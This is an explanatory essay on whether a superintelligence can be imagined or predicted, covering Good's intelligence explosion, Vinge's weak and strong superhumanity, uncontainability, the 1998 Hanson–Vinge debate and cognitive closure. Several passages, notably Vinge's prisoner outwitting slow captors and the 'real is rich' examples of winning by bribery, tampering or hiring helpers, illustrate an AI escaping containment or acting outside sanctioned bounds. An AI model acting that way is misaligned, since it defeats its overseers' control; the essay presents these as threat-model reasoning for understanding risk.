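# Imagining a superintelligence: why it is hard, and what can still be known about one

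## What is being imagined, and the four questions it raises

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. None exists yet. Since about the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have tried to work out what one would be like, usually with a computer program in mind. The hardest version to picture can also redesign its own mind and act on the physical world well enough to change almost anything in it. Imagining a superintelligence involves several different tasks, some much easier than others. People faced with the hardest version tend to resort to magic or declare the whole matter unknowable before considering the easier tasks.

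### Superintelligence

In the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a general intelligence far superior to the best human minds "in every significant cognitive domain". He counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as part of intelligence, as well as book learning. A program that beats every human at one thing may still be far from a superintelligence, because its ability isn't general.

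For this reason, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also sets a higher bar than Bostrom did, requiring a superintelligence to beat large, well-organised groups of experts rather than the best individuals. Its suggested yardstick is tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for ten years, with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. For 20,000 experts, this means surpassing 200,000 person-years of work within one year.

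The 2010 date limits which tools the experts can use, since people with better tools can do more. If the experts could use any tool, they could in principle build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and then nothing would count as beyond human ability.

A yardstick of this kind helps the imagination a little. It gives the size of the output in familiar units (roughly, a whole research field or a large corporation) but doesn't explain how the system produces it. It also doesn't imply that machines will match people on every skill at once and then surpass them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be lethal if anyone builds it with present methods. Its statement *The Problem* (2024) predicts a "strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" as AI advances. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect that the first system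 to match an ordinary person across most tasks will already be superhuman at many of them.

### Recursive self-improvement

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is the classic statement of the idea that such a machine could improve itself. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and those could design better ones again. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

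Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, found a version of the argument in Good's writing from 1959. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested a related idea ten years before that. He proposed that there is a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines. Machines below that level can build only simpler ones, while machines above it can build ones more complex than themselves, and the process can become "explosive".

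Good's inference is hard to fault as logic, but its conclusion is weaker than the word "explosion" suggests. It gives a reason to think that a machine better than every human designer could make a better machine. It leaves open how much better that machine would be, how soon it would arrive, and whether the gains would shrink from one round to the next. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. That forecast failed, though the argument does not depend on it.

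The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. A system improves its own design, and each improvement makes it better at making the next. Bostrom described the starting point as a "seed AI", a program capable of creating a smarter version of itself, which then uses its greater intelligence to do the same again, faster. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the modern use of "recursive" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reserved it for changes that raise a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its skill at some task. A chatbot that revises its own essay doesn't qualify, because the essay gets better but the chatbot gets no better at revising. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found researchers using the term more loosely, for everything from a chatbot's second draft to systems that carry out AI research on their own. It separates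 bounded self-refinement, such as the chatbot's redrafting, from the open-ended process that Good had in mind.

Self-improving AI is probably better pictured as a laboratory that gradually empties of people than as a single program rewriting its own code. The purest theoretical example of such a program is the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, an agent that may change any part of itself, but only after it has formally proved that the change is beneficial. Good's argument does not require the process to happen within one program, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can just as well run through a whole research operation, including AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, so long as the gains from one cycle feed the next. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops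 the Claude models, similarly describes an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help.

As of December 2026, AI systems are superhuman in some domains and do a growing share of AI research, but they are not superintelligent. Anthropic reported that in one narrow test a Claude model made a small AI-training program run about 52 times faster, and that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People still chose the goals. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported on experts who think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027.

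### A faster mind and a different mind

"Far more capable" can mean two things, and they place very different demands on the imagination. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge separated them in *Technological Singularity* (1993), while arguing that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner at home, with only a limited data connection to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. At that ratio, one second of the masters' time gives the prisoner eleven and a half days to plan, and one week gives about 19,000 years.

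The prisoner is an ordinary human mind running faster, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity is a mind of a different quality. To show that the difference is more than speed, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The expected answer is no. The dog would have many more dog thoughts, but it might never think of a calendar or a prime number.

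Bostrom later made much the same distinction under other names. The reference entries *Speed superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence* define the first as a system that does what a human mind can do, only much faster, and the second as one that is at least as fast as a human and also qualitatively much more intelligent. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom had already said that the qualitative advantages of machines are harder to predict than their speed and memory, and may matter more.

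A weakly superhuman mind is not so hard to picture. One thinks of a clever person and adds time, or adds colleagues. DeepMind's yardstick of expert-years fits this model, and a system could conceivably pass it through speed and sheer numbers alone. For a strongly superhuman mind the method gives out, because there is no familiar mind to speed up. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence relied on the weak model, that the best guesses would come from thinking about the strong one, and that it was hard to say precisely what the strong one would be like. (The same essay has science-fiction writers running into an "opaque wall" across the future.)

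Weak and strong superhumanity are less separate than the dog example suggests. A human-like mind with thousands of years to spare might be able to study its own brain and design a better one, which a dog cannot do. If Good was right about machine design, weak superhumanity could lead to the strong kind.

### Options beyond the board

A superhuman mind can have very few actions available to it. A chess program has exactly twenty legal moves at the start of a game, and a child who has just learned the rules can list them all but cannot foresee the plans the program will build from such moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, used this case to introduce the idea that an agent is uncontainable when an observer cannot think of all its options. The strongest chess programs are uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice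 easily contains them in the wider world, knowing, for example, that they will not knock the board over.

That last assurance disappears once the agent can act on anything. *real is rich*, a short companion entry, lists ways to win a chess game between physical players in a physical room. A player can choose a move that exploits the opponent's psychological weaknesses, but can also annoy the opponent, bribe them with sweets, drug them, swap pieces while nobody is looking, pay off the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Only the first of these is a chess move. The rules of chess determine the legal moves before play begins, but no rulebook lists everything a player could do in the room, so an observer can only write down the options that come to mind.

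Another entry in the series, *rich domain*, turns this into a two-part definition. A domain is rich, relative to some observer, when it is too large and irregular for that observer to search for all the best strategies, and when its known workings do not let the observer easily rule out some event or some route to a goal. The entry ranks a few domains from poor to rich, starting with abstract tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, followed by tic-tac-toe in the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above Go because it allows strategies from outside the game. A perfect player of the abstract game can only draw against anyone who knows the basic strategy, but a machine that could turn its own circuits into a radio and hire a bystander over the internet would have other ways to win.

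The ranking rests on judgement, not measurement. For the general claim, *real is rich* cautiously suggests that people should allow at least a one-in-three chance that they cannot contain the options of any superintelligence whose options are much wider than reporting which mathematical statements have proofs. "Anything" is also too strong if taken literally. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and that the speed of light would still limit it. The difference is that observers no longer have a complete list of its possible moves.

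### The four questions

Good expected the intelligence explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way". In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thought it unlikely that a "merely intelligent man" could predict the impact of a superintelligent machine, though he said the temptation to speculate seemed irresistible. Remarks like these mix at least four separate questions.

1. Can people predict its actions, meaning the particular things it will do next?
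2. Can people predict the results, meaning how matters will stand once it has finished?
3. Could people follow its explanation, if it gave one?
4. Could people think of its options unaided, before it acted and without a hint?

The four questions can have different answers in the same case, as an ordinary operation shows. A woman with appendicitis is about to have surgery. She cannot predict the surgeon's actions, such as where the first cut will go or which instrument the surgeon will pick up. She can predict the result with some confidence: she will wake up without an appendix and go home soon afterwards. If the surgeon tells her that the appendix is inflamed and may burst, she follows the explanation, at least in outline. But she would never have thought on her own of filling the abdomen with gas and working through a few small holes with a camera.

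People can also know each step in advance without knowing the result. A patient in a drug trial knows that a nurse will hand over one tablet each morning, but nobody knows yet whether the tablet works.

People most easily confuse the third and fourth questions. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives an example that falls between them. Someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house might well think of running river water over the walls or floor. But if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, without seeing the machine run or hearing it explained, they would not recognize it as a solution, because they don't know the facts about nature that make it work. Yudkowsky calls this strong cognitive uncontainability. It is worse than failing to think of the air conditioner, but better than being unable ever to understand it. A patient teacher could perhaps explain that a gas cools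 as it expands, and the sketch might then start to make sense.

The surgical patient can answer well because she knows what the surgeon is trying to do and that surgeons usually succeed at it. She could not be confident about the result if a stranger with unknown intentions held the scalpel. She also has the same kind of mind as the surgeon, so with ten years and a place at medical school she could learn to foresee most of the cuts and think of the options herself. It is much less clear whether people could ever catch up in this way with a strongly superhuman mind, or whether the gap would be like the one between Vinge's dog and a human.

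## Arguments over whether greater minds are unknowable

Vernor Vinge first met the problem as a young fiction writer in the 1960s, when he offered the science-fiction magazine *Analog* a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. According to *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, its editor, John W. Campbell Jr., replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The Lifeboat Foundation says Vinge told the anecdote himself in a collection of short stories.

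Novelists have mostly got round the difficulty by getting rid of the character. J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which critics usually count as the first novel about superhuman intelligence, has its boy genius die before he can do much. In Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) the superhumans hide from the world for a time, and then choose to die when the world finds them threatening. Vinge's own advice, according to the reference entry *Vinge law*, was to keep such minds out of sight, or to bring them in only after some catastrophe has reduced them to a mortal level. An author who really knew how a much cleverer character would think would have to be that clever too. (Outside fiction this thought goes by the name of Vingean uncertainty: nobody can foresee a smarter agent's exact moves, though its success may be foreseeable.)

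Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's ruling silly because his magazine described space travel decades before NASA existed and atomic bombs before 1945. The comparison is not quite fair to Campbell. A writer in 1940 could describe a rocket from the outside without knowing how to build one, but a story about a genius at work has to include the genius's plan, which limits the genius to plans the author can understand.

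Authors can spend a month on an idea that a character has in a minute, and they can choose the solution first and build the problem around it, as detective novelists do. These advantages are enough to portray weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that only runs faster. Campbell may well have been right about a mind of a different quality, but only in the sense that people couldn't think of its options unaided. His letter doesn't settle whether they could follow such a mind's explanations or predict what it would achieve.

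### The wall and the goldfish

By 1993 Vinge was applying the writer's difficulty to the real future. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to what technology might really do, had once been able to place superhuman minds millions of years away. Vinge wrote that they now faced an "opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to the unknowable. He would be surprised, he wrote, if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

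Vinge expected strangeness mainly because of how superhuman minds might communicate. Human minds are separate and can share only a little information at a time through words. Strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts at many different rates, some far higher than speech allows. They might copy or merge parts of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Vinge thought that even the ordinary ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds, and so would fit the new era badly. He thus gave a fairly detailed description of a future that was supposed to be hidden behind an opaque wall.

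Elsewhere Vinge compared people facing posthumans with goldfish facing people, "permanently clueless" about the world around them. (In these debates, posthumans are whatever superhuman minds come after humanity, including altered humans.) This is a much stronger claim than his comparison with an opaque wall, because a wall blocks the view only from where people stand now and they might see clearly once past it, whereas a goldfish stays clueless however long it lives among people.

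### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) therefore focused on Vinge's version of it. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. I. J. Good was invited but did not take part. Vinge replied to the comments, and a two-week open discussion followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group that wanted to transform humanity through technology. Brin and colleagues (2013) later reprinted comments from the exchange in *Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

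In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. This group had few such doubts. They complained most often that a greater mind would be unknowable.

Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison, which assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence and that none can understand minds far above it. He argued that the sciences of mind instead show a sharp break between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a very wide range of claims. Human ancestors crossed that break when they acquired language. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of understanding anything in the abstract. A creature that can think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general should be able to grasp the general nature of minds more capable than its own.

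Hanson allowed that the best account of future minds may need concepts that nobody has yet. But he saw little reason why people couldn't learn or invent those concepts, and pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He also cited Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which Vinge used present-day ideas about minds to work out the Tines, doglike aliens who form one mind per pack. Hanson thought our view of the future fades gradually into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has, rather than stopping at a wall, as Vinge believed.

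To support his argument, Hanson said that some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail, and that CYC, a large hand-built database of common-sense facts, needed less explaining than most. Few people would now say that CYC understood very much, which weakens his example. A program can store a sentence in a general-purpose language without grasping it, and the whole argument depends on how much more than storage such a language provides. But Hanson's point about the goldfish still holds. An animal with no abstract thought is poor evidence about what happens when a creature capable of abstract thought meets a more capable one.

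A few weeks earlier, on the same mailing list, Hanson had replied to a gentler comparison. Another member had likened people before the singularity to children trying to understand adults, and concluded that nobody could say anything meaningful. In *Human Speculation on Posthuman Minds & Motives*, Hanson (1998) concluded the opposite, because children spend their time working out the adult world and nearly all of them succeed. That is true, but they succeed partly because their brains grow into adult ones while adults teach them. An unaltered human studying a posthuman would have only the teaching.

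### What the insects know

Hal Finney, a programmer, accepted a comparison with insects, which is even more humbling than the one with goldfish, but argued that people could still know something about posthumans. The usual argument is that insects have no understanding of people, so people will have none of posthumans. Finney (1998) pointed out that insects probably have no understanding of anything, so their failure to understand humans in particular isn't significant. To make the analogy work, one has to replace "understanding" with something that insects do have.

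Finney substituted the idea of a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators, and rests when it needs to. Even if it does this as mechanically as a robot, its behaviour carries information about how its surroundings work. One can then ask whether that model handles human beings as well as it handles everything else, and on the whole it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which serves them well because some people want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long flourished alongside people, often at people's expense. These insects don't understand human institutions such as mortgages, but their models cover everything they were trying to predict. By the same reasoning, people might draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans while missing nearly all of their mental life.

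The example has two weaknesses. First, insects got their rules from natural selection, which took many generations and killed individuals with worse rules. Those rules work on humans so far as humans resemble older dangers, but they fail on new ones such as electric lamps, which moths circle, and insecticides, which kill most of a population before resistance spreads. People meeting the first superintelligence would not have had generations of trial and error. Second, Finney's standard is low, because an insect cares about so little. People would want to know whether they will keep their freedom, their work and their children's future. If all they learned from a model was to stay out of the way, most of those questions would remain unanswered.

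Even so, Finney's argument defeats the blanket claim. Ignorance of a mind's thoughts doesn't imply ignorance of everything it will do.

### Prediction and steering

Early in his career, Nick Bostrom complained that people were using the word "singularity" for several things, and he separated three claims. "Verticality" is the claim that technology will at some point develop extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the claim that someone will create superhuman AI. "Unpredictability" is the claim that people can predict nothing beyond a certain time, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three. But fast change and superhuman machines could both arrive without making the future unpredictable, and Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had included unpredictability in the definition, where it created a "mental block".

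Taken strictly, Unpredictability is the claim that people cannot learn about the world after superintelligence, not just that they know little about it. Bostrom argued that if this were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would lead to better results.

Most people who say the future is unknowable rarely act as if they believed it. In his 1993 essay, for example, Vinge argues that people are free to set the initial conditions and so make the outcome less hostile to themselves, though he admits that the right nudge may not be clear. Someone who thought the future strictly unknowable could not even hope to find a better nudge. This inconsistency doesn't prove that the future is predictable, since a belief can be discouraging and still be true.

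Bostrom also offered some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many competing superintelligences, which he doubted, then economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. His most ambitious suggestion was the "track hypothesis":

1. A superintelligence with advanced technology will have great power to make the world fit its values.
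2. Its values will be those its creators gave it, unless they make a serious mistake.
3. Only a fairly small number of values are plausible candidates, namely those that many of the most influential people hold when someone builds the first superintelligence.
4. Each of these values picks out a best state of the world, the one that contains as much as possible of whatever the value counts as good. Bostrom called such a state an attractor.
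5. The world will therefore probably settle into one of a few attractors. The possible courses of history are like railway tracks: once events are on one, they run to its end.

If this is right, one can predict where the world ends up while knowing almost nothing about how it gets there. But Bostrom acknowledged that if the winning value is pleasure, for example, it might still be very hard to work out what arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and people might have no idea what it would be like to live in such a world. In that sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but people could still usefully predict much of what posthumans do.

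The argument depends mostly on its second step. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. Builders can, however, produce by accident something they would never choose. If they can miss the values they aim at, the list of tracks becomes a long list of possible mistakes rather than a short list of popular values, and surveying influential people's opinions would not help much in narrowing it down. The fourth step is also open to question, because most people care about several things at once and have never said how they would trade them off, so their values may not determine a single best state.

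Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist, objected that the unknowability claim closes off inquiry, much as some Christians' appeal to "It is the Will of God" does. Vinge and Hanson both quote him, and Hanson added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for even attempting an analysis. The complaint was probably accurate about how people behave when they reach the subject, but like Bostrom's point about steering, it concerns the consequences of a belief and leaves open whether the belief is correct.

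The disagreement is partly about what "unpredictable" means. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted in the exchange that a useful prediction need not be certain and only has to rate some futures as more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it would have been odd to call the result unpredictable. The world after superintelligence would be unpredictable in the strict sense only if people had no grounds for preferring one guess to another.

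Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, thought that unknowability depended on the observer. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because each observer has a different horizon, which moves as the observer does. He said that most people have never tried to understand how technology and society are changing, so they have already reached the point of incomprehension.

### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

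In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two statements: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could grasp higher ones in a general way. He called the milder claim very credible, but his intuition still favoured the strong one.

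The milder claim is much easier to defend but much less informative. It compares future progress with past progress without saying how large the difference is, so it is consistent with both Hanson's fog and Vinge's wall. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and moved the dispute to timing. Nearly everyone would agree that a billion years of technical progress could produce a world very hard to envision. Vinge's radical claim was that this might happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted an argument for that speed.

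On 16 September Vinge wrote to the list that his two statements left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. He said he enjoyed speculating about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and he ranked several scenarios by likelihood. Hanson gave up, answering "O.K. Uncle", and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans.

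Vinge had also begun to find a less alien superhuman plausible. Much of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the conscious part may be quite small. A superhuman might likewise have a self-aware part no deeper than a person's, supplied with results by an enormous unconscious part. To others it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, thought companies were already minds of this kind, since a chief executive is an ordinary human who bases decisions on more work than any human could do.

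This picture helps us imagine the superhuman's character, but not follow its conclusions. People with good intuition often can't say where their ideas came from. If the self-aware part of the machine were in the same position, it might give no better reason than "it seemed right".

### Ideas closed to a kind of mind

In 1998, nobody could show whether a mind with language might still be permanently unable to understand some ideas. Philosophers had been debating this question for over twenty years, usually without considering machines.

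The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Reflections on Language* (1975), divided the things people don't know into problems, which they have some idea how to approach, and mysteries, on which they have made no headway, perhaps because the human mind isn't equipped for them. He took mysteries seriously because of how children learn language. They learn quickly from scattered examples because they are biologically prepared for certain kinds of language, and the same preparation would make a very different kind hard or impossible to learn naturally. If people have a similar gift for constructing scientific theories, it should have limits for the same reason. Chomsky often gives the example of a rat, which can learn complicated mazes but can't be trained to turn at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on), because it lacks the concept of a prime number.

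Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, generalized the point in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Any mind whose nature limits the concepts it can form will be unable to think some thoughts, and Fodor doubted that a plausible theory of the human mind could avoid some such limit. This is easy to accept, but it doesn't show that any of the missing thoughts are true, important, or useful to a superintelligence.

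Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual name, cognitive closure, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. Closure depends on the type of mind, so a monkey may be able to understand things that a rat cannot, and a human things that a monkey cannot. McGinn proposed that humans are closed to the property of the brain that produces consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection, which reveals nothing about brain tissue, and they observe brain tissue through the senses, which show it as an object in space but never reveal an experience. McGinn argued that any theory people build from one of these sources will be limited to what that source reveals, and so will miss the property that links the brain to experience. That property would be perfectly natural, and another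 kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

If McGinn is right, a superintelligence could know at least one thing that it could never explain to people. But the evidence is weak, because people working on a problem can't tell whether it is closed to humans or merely very hard. Many nineteenth-century thinkers believed that no arrangement of chemicals could explain life, and they too could point to a long record of failure.

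The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the comparison with animals in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, whereas people understand the questions they supposedly cannot answer. There seem to be no known cases of a creature that can understand a question but is by nature unable to understand the answer. This is a good reply to McGinn, because people can state the mystery he describes. It is weaker against Fodor, because people would not notice questions they were unable to ask. They might learn that such questions exist only if a superintelligence repeatedly tried and failed to explain one to them.

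### Weaker and stronger machines

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied the idea of closure to AI and argued for two limits. First, some decisions of an advanced AI have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. Second, people cannot completely understand a completely accurate explanation of some decisions, even if someone supplies it. He supports this with results in computer science showing that simpler kinds of machine cannot recognise some patterns that more powerful kinds recognise easily. His separate proof about unpredictability concerns foreseeing an AI's decisions, not understanding them afterwards.

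The simplest of these results is that no finite automaton can accept exactly those strings that consist of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads a string one letter at a time, changes state with each letter, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. If a machine with *k* states is run separately on no *a*'s, one *a*, two *a*'s, and so on up to *k*, it receives *k* + 1 different inputs but has only *k* states to end in. Two of the inputs, say *i* *a*'s and *j* *a*'s, must therefore leave it in the same state. If *i* *b*'s are then added to each, the machine must accept both strings or reject both. But only the first string fits the pattern, so the machine gets one of them wrong. Adding a memory that works like a stack of plates solves the problem,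 because the machine can put a plate on for each *a* and take one off for each *b*.

At each step in this hierarchy, the weaker machine cannot solve some problems that the stronger one can, however cleverly someone programs it. This seems like the gap between the goldfish and its owner, but a superintelligence would belong to the same class as a person. A brain with no outside help has a finite memory, so it is no more powerful than a finite automaton with an astronomical number of states. The same is true of any computer that fits inside the observable universe, though a superintelligence would have far more states than a person. With as much extra memory as it needs, either a brain or a computer reaches the top of the hierarchy, the Turing machine, which can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

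Someone can also understand a pattern without being able to recognise every instance of it. A reader who has followed the last two paragraphs understands the pattern of equal *a*'s and *b*'s, but could not reliably check by eye a string a million letters long. Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy is also very demanding. Nobody has a completely accurate and comprehensible explanation of why a particular cloud has its shape, yet meteorologists understand clouds quite well. If people could learn the main reasons for a superintelligence's decision, and could tell that nothing important was missing, they would have most of what they want from an explanation. Checking that nothing important was missing may be harder than learning the main reasons.

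### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that any other mind can. A computer that can perform a small set of basic operations can, given enough memory and time, carry out any computation that any other computer can. A mind is a physical process, and on Deutsch's account such a computer can simulate any physical process. A person with enough time and storage could therefore, in principle, work through the same steps as any superhuman mind. The two would differ only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology. Sullivan had used a similar argument against Vinge in 1998, comparing the gap between people and superhumans to one between computers with different amounts of memory.

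Deutsch also argues that a small change can sometimes take a system from a limited range to an unlimited one. For example, picture-writing needs a new sign for each new word, but an alphabet can spell words that nobody has thought of yet. He thinks the human ability to create explanations made such a jump, and that no greater range is left to reach. In his view, claiming that some part of nature lies beyond all human explanation is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

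The claim about computers is well supported, at least for finite physical systems. The step from computing to explaining has much weaker support. A universal computer can run any program, but someone still has to find the program, and a person may be able to follow each step of a calculation without understanding its purpose. Deutsch himself holds that nobody yet knows how minds create explanations. It is hard to be sure that this ability has no limits without knowing how it works.

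The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick defend a more modest optimism. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), they accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of failure. People may be unable to represent the truth about something, or they may represent it correctly but lack an intuitive feel for it. Lacking that feel for a theory does not prove that people are unable to represent it. In quantum mechanics, for example, physicists can write down the equations and predict experiments to many decimal places, but they still disagree about what the equations mean.

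Boudry, Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis added in *The End of Science?* (2020) that people keep extending their minds with external devices such as mathematical notation, instruments and metaphors. Nobody can list in advance all the ways these devices can combine, and without such a list nobody can confidently say that the human mind has reached its limit. Chomsky's rat, by contrast, has no notation to help it with prime numbers and no records from other rats to learn from.

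People can also extend their understanding by working together. Hanson had argued that individuals can handle only limited complexity but that humanity as a whole has no such limit. Sullivan gave the example of the Boeing 747, which no single person fully understands. A 2015 paper measuring the mass of the Higgs boson has more than 5,000 authors, and probably none of them could defend every part of it alone.

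Shared understanding of this kind is possible only when the work divides into parts that are each simple enough for one person to understand, with fairly simple connections between them. Aircraft and physics experiments usually meet this condition. Engineers design an aeroplane that way on purpose, so that the person responsible for the landing gear needs to know only a few facts about the wings. A superintelligence working alone would have no reason to arrange its plans like this, so ten thousand people could each check a piece of a plan without anyone being able to explain why the whole plan would work.

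### Unlimited time and paper

According to the universality argument, people could understand anything given enough time and paper, but it matters how much they would need. A single modern AI chip performs around a thousand trillion operations a second. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the chip's work. All eight billion people, sharing the work perfectly, would need about a day and a half. A superintelligence might use millions of chips for months.

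Even a person who managed to finish the calculation might understand no more than before. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer Chinese questions by matching symbols. The people outside read fluent replies, but the man has no idea what he has told them. A well-known reply from Searle's critics is that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese even though the man alone doesn't. Even if this is correct, it doesn't help someone who hopes to follow a superintelligence by hand, because the understanding would belong to the whole system of person, pencil and paper, and the person would remain as puzzled as before.

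Unlimited time and paper is too generous a standard for what a mind can understand. A few simple operations are enough for universal computation, so the rat would also meet the standard if someone could train it to press one of a few levers according to a written table. A standard that counts the rat as capable of number theory doesn't capture the difference that Chomsky was describing.

Requiring one person to hold every detail in mind at once is too strict a standard for understanding, because by that test nobody understands a 747. People usually say someone understands a plan if that person can say what would happen if part of it changed, notice when a step is wrong, and use the idea somewhere else. The person doesn't need to know every detail to do this, but does need an explanation much shorter than the plan itself, in time to make a decision.

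Mathematics has a well-known example of people getting the details without the explanation. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof reduces the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked. A mathematician can follow any one case and see why the cases together settle the question. Many were still unhappy, because going through the cases gave them little sense of why the answer should be four.

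A superintelligence might do better than a long list, since it could be a far better teacher than any human and might find short explanations where people had found only long ones. But no teacher can shorten everything. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* binary digits and fewer than 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> descriptions more than ten digits shorter, so in any given code fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten digits. Unlike random strings, most successful plans presumably have some structure that a teacher could point to. Researchers can measure how much of that structure people can absorb, and have begun to do so by teaching chess grandmasters ideas taken from a superhuman program.

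## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts Campbell's point that an author can't work out exactly what a much cleverer character would do, but he doesn't think this leaves people as ignorant as Vinge supposed. Like the surgical patient, people can often predict the result without knowing the steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend drives him to the airport. The visitor can't predict a single turn, but he expects to arrive at the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town.

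Most forecasts work forward from a known starting point. Astronomers, for example, calculate where the planets will be from where they are now, so they also get every position on the way. The visitor can predict only where he will end up, but he doesn't need to know where he started. He does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

A reader of the essay objected that every control system behaves this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows how warm the room will be next week, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader was right that this isn't mysterious. But the thermostat's owner can't predict the heating because he doesn't know what the weather will be, whereas a weaker chess player can't predict a stronger one's moves even though both can see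 the whole board.

### Why a stronger player's moves are hard to predict

Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could make those moves against Kasparov and do as well as Deep Blue did. So anyone who can't play that well can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves. That includes its programmers, who gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it better at chess than they were.

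Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. A club player can still guess many of Deep Blue's moves, such as a recapture after it loses a piece. The argument only rules out guessing enough of them to play as well as Deep Blue.

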